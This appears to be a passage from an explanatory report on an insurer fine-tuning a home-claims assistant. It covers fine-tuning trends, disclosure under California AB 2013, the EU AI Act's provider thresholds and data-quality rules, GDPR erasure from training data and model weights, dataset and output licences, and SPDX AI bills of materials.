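*The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* (2026) argues that the big laboratories make their models less general by training them for a handful of uses and to work in the laboratories' own harnesses, the software that gives a model tools and instructions. Its example is a developer, Mario Zechner, who struggled to get particular behaviour from a GPT model in an open-source harness. One developer's difficulty doesn't establish a trend, but the argument matters to the insurer because its assistant has an unusual output format and runs inside the insurer's own software. The 250-message trial would show if newer models were getting worse at such things.

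Little data exists on how many companies fine-tune. In 2024, OpenAI counted thousands of organisations that had trained hundreds of thousands of models since August 2023. Each organisation had trained dozens of models or more on average, so many were probably experiments. In a February 2026 post, Microsoft cited "hundreds of customers" and trillions of tokens for fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. These figures cover different products and years, so they can't show whether use has fallen, but they suggest that only a minority of companies fine-tuned, some of them very heavily.

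Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, describes such a split in Sawers's article. In Voss's account, a few companies, such as the coding-tool makers Cursor and Cognition, train models more than ever, using data from their own products, while everyone else now works on prompts, tools and tests. Arize and Tessl, the article's publisher, both sell products for the second group, so they have an interest in this account. It still fits the evidence better than the claim that fine-tuning is finished, because a drop in demand for OpenAI's self-serve product reveals little about companies that train open-weight models on their own machines.

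The six promises of payment in the insurer's trial matter more to it than a general answer. If the next base model, given only a prompt, makes no such promises, the insurer can stop fine-tuning and save the cost of hosting. To find that out, it would still need the policy, the test questions and the handlers' judgements.

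## What the law asks a company to record about fine-tuning data

Suppose the insurer fine-tunes an open-weight model on conversations with its customers, then offers the assistant in California and the European Union. California requires it to publish a summary of the training data. In the EU, its main duty regarding this data comes from data protection law, because the AI Act's rules on training data mostly apply to high-risk systems and the developers of general-purpose models.

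| Rule | Applies from | Applies to the claims assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR: erase a customer's data on request | 25 May 2018 | Yes, with exceptions |
| AI Act: document a general-purpose model | 2 August 2025 | No, the insurer uses too little computation |
| California AB 2013: publish a summary of training data | 1 January 2026 | Yes |
| AI Act: tell users that they are talking to an AI | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
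| AI Act: mark generated text so that software can detect it | 2 December 2026 | Probably |
| AI Act: meet data quality criteria for listed high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 | Probably not |

The last three dates come from Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed the rules for the listed high-risk uses by 16 months. Many older guides give the previous date, 2 August 2026.

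### California's AB 2013

AB 2013 applies to anyone who builds a generative AI system for the public or "substantially modifies" one. The text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) defines a substantial modification as an update that materially changes a system's functionality or performance, "including the results of retraining or fine tuning". Foley & Lardner, in *I Build Generative AI Technology* (2024), reads this as covering a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model. Alston & Bird's *California passes generative AI training transparency bill* lists support chatbots among the systems the law could affect. The law has no exemption for small companies.

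The insurer therefore has to post its summary before Californians can use the assistant, and update it before each later release that materially changes the assistant. Letting the assistant approve small claims would almost certainly be a material change, while correcting three labels probably wouldn't be.

The summary has to cover twelve topics:

- who owns the datasets or where they came from, and how they serve the system's purpose
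- how many data points they contain (a range is enough) and of what type, which for labelled data means the types of label
- whether they include material under copyright, trademark or patent, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
- whether they include personal information or aggregate consumer information
- how and why the developer cleaned or changed them
- when the developer collected them and first used them
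- whether the developer used synthetic data

The law's definition of training includes testing and validation, so the insurer's 500 test questions belong in the summary too. The law is less clear on whether the insurer must also describe the base model's data, which it rarely knows. The duty covers data "used by the developer to train" the system, so describing its own data is probably enough. The insurer could also name the base model and link to the summary published by that model's developer.

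The law asks only for a high-level summary, and some published ones are very general. OpenAI's groups the data for all its systems into broad sources such as public material, partners, users and human trainers, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

#### The lawsuit by xAI

xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued California in December 2025 to block the law. It argued that its datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also argues that the state is forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment. California replies that the summaries are facts that help consumers choose between models, and that the law regulates only commercial speech, according to MLex's *California AG defends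 data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Courts allow more regulation of commercial speech than of most other speech. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation, supports California in the case (Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026)).

On 4 March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend enforcement against xAI. Popular AI reports that the appeal court heard arguments on 18 November and hadn't ruled by 28 November, so the law remains in effect. The appeal concerns temporary relief for xAI, so a win for xAI wouldn't necessarily allow the insurer to stop publishing.

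AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. According to a legislative analysis, the state would likely enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, and the state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor compliance.

### When fine-tuning makes a company a model provider in the EU

Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when these duties pass to a company that modifies someone else's model. They pass if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses one third of the computation that went into training the original model.

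The insurer is nowhere near that. Suppose its base model has 8 billion weights and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. A common estimate is six operations per weight for each token:

$$6\times(8\times10^{9})\times(15\times10^{12})=7.2\times10^{23}$$

The threshold is then $2.4\times10^{23}$ operations. If the insurer's fine-tuning processes 10 million tokens, the same formula gives $4.8\times10^{17}$ operations, or 1/500,000 of the threshold. If the insurer neither knew nor could estimate the compute used to train the original model, the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model would be a third of $10^{23}$ operations, which is still about 70,000 times what the fine-tuning uses.

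The European Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below the threshold, according to its *General FAQ*. Even a company above it would have to document only its modification, including the new training data. The guidelines aren't legally binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

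A company can also become a provider regardless of how much computation it uses. If a developer releases a model outside the EU and clearly excludes its use in the EU, a company that builds the model into a product for the EU market counts as the provider of the whole model. The insurer would then have to document training data it has never seen, so it should check the base model's licence for such an exclusion before it pays for any labels.

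### Data quality for high-risk uses

The Act's high-risk uses include pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, but not home insurance claims, so the insurer's assistant is probably not high-risk. However, under draft guidance that Mayer Brown summarises, a system presented as broadly applicable counts as high-risk unless its provider excludes the high-risk uses. The insurer should therefore state in its instructions and sales material that the assistant handles only questions about home claims.

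If the insurer later used the same model to rank job applicants, it would need much better records. The amended Article 10 in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies the original Act's quality criteria to training, validation and test data, which must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The provider must also be able to show where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned it, and how the provider checked it for bias. After Google's audit of HH-RLHF, a provider can't safely assume that a popular public dataset meets this standard.

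Checking for bias may require data that the insurer would normally avoid, such as customers' health or ethnic origin. For example, it might want to know whether the assistant gives worse answers to customers who mention a disability. The amendment's new Article 4a allows the use of such data even for systems that aren't high-risk, but only if the check is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data wouldn't work. The insurer has to record its reasons, keep other parties away from the data, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias. It should therefore plan to do this work without a labelling vendor.

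### When a customer asks for erasure

The AI Act leaves the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in place. Under Article 17 of the GDPR, people can have their personal data erased in several situations, such as when a company no longer needs it or when they withdraw the consent the company relied on. The company normally has one month to act. It can refuse if it needs the data for a legal claim, but while this may justify keeping a claims file, it hardly justifies keeping a second copy for training. These rules may change, as a separate amendment to the GDPR was awaiting final approval in July, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*.

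Finding the data is harder than deleting it. A message about a burst pipe might appear in one reference response, two preference pairs and a test question, and a model may have written variants of it. The labelling vendor may also hold a copy, and the GDPR generally requires the insurer to tell the vendor about the erasure. Searching for the customer's name won't work if the insurer removed names before labelling, but the remaining text can still be personal data, because the accident may identify the customer or the insurer may be able to match the message to a claim.

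The insurer therefore needs a protected index linking each customer to the identifiers of their records. Each record derived from another should also carry its source's identifier. NVIDIA reduced this problem for its employee chatbot by not keeping complete question-and-answer pairs.

Version control makes erasure harder, because deleting a message from the latest version of a file in Git leaves it in earlier versions. The insurer can avoid this by storing each text once, outside Git, and having each dataset version list only identifiers. Deleting the text then removes it from every version. After that, the insurer can't rebuild the old versions exactly, so it should record which identifier it removed, when and why, without naming the customer.

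A handler can often replace the deleted message with an invented one, because the claims assistant needs examples of customers asking about burst pipes, not this particular customer's message.

#### The trained weights

Regulators disagree about whether erasure extends to a model trained on the message. In 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that language models don't store personal data, so people's rights apply to a system's inputs and outputs but not to the model itself. Later that year, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, was more cautious. It wrote in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of getting that data out of it is insignificant, whether by extraction or through ordinary questions. Authorities have to decide this case by case, and they can order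 a developer that used data unlawfully to retrain or even delete the model.

The insurer can get some evidence of whether its own model has memorised private details by giving it the start of a customer's message and checking whether it fills in the rest. Because SFT teaches the model to reproduce only the handler's response, the model is more likely to memorise a private detail if the handler repeated it in that response.

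"Machine unlearning" is an attempt to remove the influence of particular data from a model without retraining it from scratch. Many methods fine-tune the model to make the unwanted text less likely and preserve everything else. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that models treated this way still retained 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge on average. When they stored the weights with only four bits each, a common way to save memory, the figure rose to 83%, because the unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding mostly undid it.

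The insurer can avoid relying on these methods by deleting the records and fine-tuning the original base model again. Each new model needs testing, so it makes sense to handle several requests together, as long as each customer gets an answer in time. The insurer also has to retrain or delete the older model it keeps in reserve, because a rollback to it would bring the customer's data back into use.

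Retraining removes only what the insurer added. If the customer also posted the story on a public forum, the base model may have learned it there, and the insurer would have little way of knowing.

### Licences on datasets and model outputs

A dataset that anyone can download isn't always free for commercial use. NVIDIA released HelpSteer2 under a Creative Commons licence that allows commercial use with attribution. LIMA's 1,000 examples have a non-commercial licence, which excludes uses "primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage". Training a customer-service assistant on them would be hard to defend under that wording. A mixture may contain data under several licences, so the insurer should record the licence for each source, not just for the finished dataset.

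Text written by a commercial model may also be subject to the provider's terms. In 2025, the business terms of both OpenAI and Anthropic barred customers from using outputs to develop competing models. A claims assistant probably doesn't compete with ChatGPT, but a general-purpose chatbot might. The insurer would face this question when it moved from GPT-4.1 mini to an open-weight model, because its old preference pairs may contain answers from GPT-4.1 mini. It would also face the question if it used UltraFeedback, an openly licensed collection that includes answers from OpenAI's models. It is unsettled whether a provider's terms bind someone who only downloads such a collection.

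Providers revise their terms, so the insurer should record which model generated each answer and on what date, and save a copy of the terms in force that day. Without those records, it might have to discard a whole dataset to be sure of removing one provider's text.

### A machine-readable record

A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a piece of software, in a format that programs can read. SPDX is an international standard for such lists. Version 3.0 added profiles for AI models and datasets, which together can form an AI bill of materials. Rajbahadur and colleagues mention that one of the Huawei researchers behind the later study of FMware co-led the SPDX group that worked on this.

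The table fills in the main dataset fields for the insurer.

| SPDX field | The insurer's entry | Related topic in AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| `originatedBy` | The insurer | Source or owner |
| `intendedUse` | Training an assistant for questions about home claims; not for pricing or recruitment | Purpose |
| `datasetType` | Text | Type of data, but not type of label |
| `datasetSize` | 5,500,000 bytes | None: AB 2013 asks for the number of data points |
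| `dataCollectionProcess` | Customer messages from January to June 2026; answers by claims handlers and a language model | Source, collection period, synthetic data |
| `dataPreprocessing` | Removed names, addresses and policy numbers to protect customers; a second handler reviewed every response | Cleaning and its purpose |
| `hasSensitivePersonalInformation` | Yes, because some messages mention illness | Personal information, in part |
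| `knownBias` | Few claims for subsidence | None |
| `datasetUpdateMechanism` | New version after each policy change or erasure | None |

A separate entry describes the model, and a `trainedOn` link connects it to the exact dataset version. Software can follow these links to list every model trained on a given version, so nobody has to keep that list by hand.

The insurer could write most of its California summary from this file. It would have to add the number of examples, the types of label, the date it first used the data and whether the data includes aggregate consumer information. It couldn't rely on a "no" in the SPDX field for personal information, because that rules out only sensitive details, and a dataset full of ordinary names and addresses would still need a "yes" in California. To satisfy AB 2013, the insurer would also have to post the information on its website.

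The same file would be a useful start on the AI Act's documentation for a high-risk system, but writing "few claims for subsidence" under `knownBias` doesn't make the data representative. The insurer also can't use the file to answer an erasure request, because it describes the dataset as a whole. The index that links customers to records has to be a separate file with much tighter access, because an SPDX file is meant for sharing.
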